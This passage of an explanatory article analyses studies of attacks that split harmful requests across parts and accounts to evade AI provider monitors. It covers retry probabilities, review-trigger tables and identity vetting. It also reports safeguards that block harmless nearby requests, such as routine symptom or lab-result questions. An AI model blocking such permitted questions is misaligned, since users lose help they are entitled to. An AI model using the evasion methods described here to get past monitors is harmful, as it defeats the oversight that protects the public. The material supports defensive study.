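or zero if B is greater than D. In the study's data, D was 1,998 out of 11,393 innocent requests. A provider that limited itself to blocking 1% of those requests could not get the success rate below about 94%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request was for.

The defender does much better if innocent users keep the same recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new ones, because the provider can then be stricter with newcomers. In the most favourable case, this stopped every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of innocent requests. But with that share limited to 1%, the attacker's success rate rose to 37% with two attempts at each part and 92% with sixteen.

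Retries help him so much because he needs each part only once. If he needs n parts, each attempt gets through with probability a and he can make R attempts at each part, his chance of getting them all is

[1 − (1 − a)^R]^n,

assuming that the attempts are independent. With three parts and a 50% chance per attempt, he succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt at each and 91% with five. In the experiments, a program that learned only from whether requests got through reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for a fixed approach.

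Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on the data, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor. None reliably stopped the attacks while keeping false alarms within the limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, the attacks' success rate was at least 99% after one attempt and 100% after two. A hypothetical monitor given the identity of whoever was combining the answers stopped every attack without blocking any innocent request.

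These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the two studies used different kinds of innocent requests. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, which a monitor can often distinguish from pieces of a hacking campaign. Sun and colleagues used synthetic programming tasks and deliberately chose innocent requests that a monitor can't distinguish from pieces of an attack. Real traffic is probably somewhere in between, but neither study measured where it falls.

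The theorem also concerns split tasks, but a phishing kit requested in a single disguised prompt is harmful by itself. A good output guard can therefore still catch it without knowing who sent the prompt.

### One submission or eighty

How much monitoring helps depends mainly on how many submissions the attacker makes. Suppose a monitor begins a review once it has linked five suspicious requests. Suppose also that each submission has a fixed, independent chance of looking suspicious enough and landing in the right cluster. This is how often the attacker would trigger a review:

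| Submissions | 50% chance each | 20% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 62% | 3% |
| 20 | 99% | 37% |
| 80 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The blind attacker never triggers a review, because the monitor has nothing to compare his message with. An attacker who makes 10 or 20 submissions might trigger one, but careful preparation makes this less likely because he needs fewer attempts and each one looks less suspicious. An attacker who makes 80 is almost certain to trigger one unless he can keep the monitor from linking his requests.

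A monitor can still catch a blind attacker who uses a prompt that other people have sent. The provider can also search stored conversations for a jailbreak after learning about it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic reviewed recent usage after a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, and found no evidence that anyone had got truly dangerous content past its safeguards. After a search like this, the provider can ban an attacker or report them to the police, but the attacker will already have the reply.

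Monitoring reduces users' privacy because the provider has to keep and compare the messages of people who have done nothing suspicious. But a provider that keeps more messages will catch attackers who are more patient.

### Checking who is asking

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider that can't link accounts to one another needs some other source of evidence or control. It could find a more reliable way to link accounts, make new ones harder to open or restrict what each customer may do. An identity check does some of this before the first submission, so it is one of the few measures here that can affect the blind attacker. He may be unwilling to put his name to the request, and a ban is a bigger setback if he can't open another account.

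Providers can also vary safeguards by customer. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes programmes for GPT-5.6 that reserve the most sensitive cyber and biology capabilities for vetted defenders. Mathrubhumi's *Too dangerous for public?* reports a similar arrangement, called Daybreak, for GPT-6 Astra, and says the commercial version suppresses help with offensive exploits. An attacker outside such a programme can spend three weeks perfecting his wording for a version in which the capabilities he wants are restricted.

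Vetting lets a provider give real defenders more help without giving it to everybody. The alternative is to be cautious with all users. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that lie close to dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With this margin in place, everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results sometimes made the system switch to a weaker model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced switches after biology questions by about 85%.

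Vetting will also turn away some people with good reasons to ask. A student or an independent security researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Others lack the documents a provider accepts, or have reason to fear a record linking their name to their questions. Determined misusers may still get through with stolen access keys or someone else's approved account. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let people prove they have passed a check without revealing their names. These would reduce the loss of privacy, but someone would still have to decide who passes.
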